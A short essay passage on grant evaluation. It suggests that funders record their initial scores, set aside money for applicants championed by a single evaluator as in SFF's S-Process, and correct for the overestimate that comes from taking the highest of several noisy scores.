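Some funders already have most of what they need to do this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes recommenders setting their own values for each application and then adjusting them through discussion. A fund that keeps the first scores can later check whether those or the revised ones better predicted who did good work. ARM Fund managers could give a quick score before opening the lead investigator's assessment.

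Finally, a funder can reserve some money for people whom only one evaluator rates highly. Averaging tends to exclude them. On the ARM Fund's scale, one +5 and three zeros average 1.25, well below the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, each SFF recommender controls part of the money, and they take turns giving $1,000 to whichever application they value most at that point. An applicant with one strong supporter and 11 indifferent readers can therefore still get funding.

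The supporter will often be wrong. If six evaluators make independent and equally noisy judgments, the highest score will on average overestimate the applicant by about 1.3 standard deviations of the noise. A funder should therefore keep these grants small and ask the supporter to write down what the others missed. After a year or two, someone who hasn't seen the original scores could judge the results alongside those of people whom every evaluator moderately liked.
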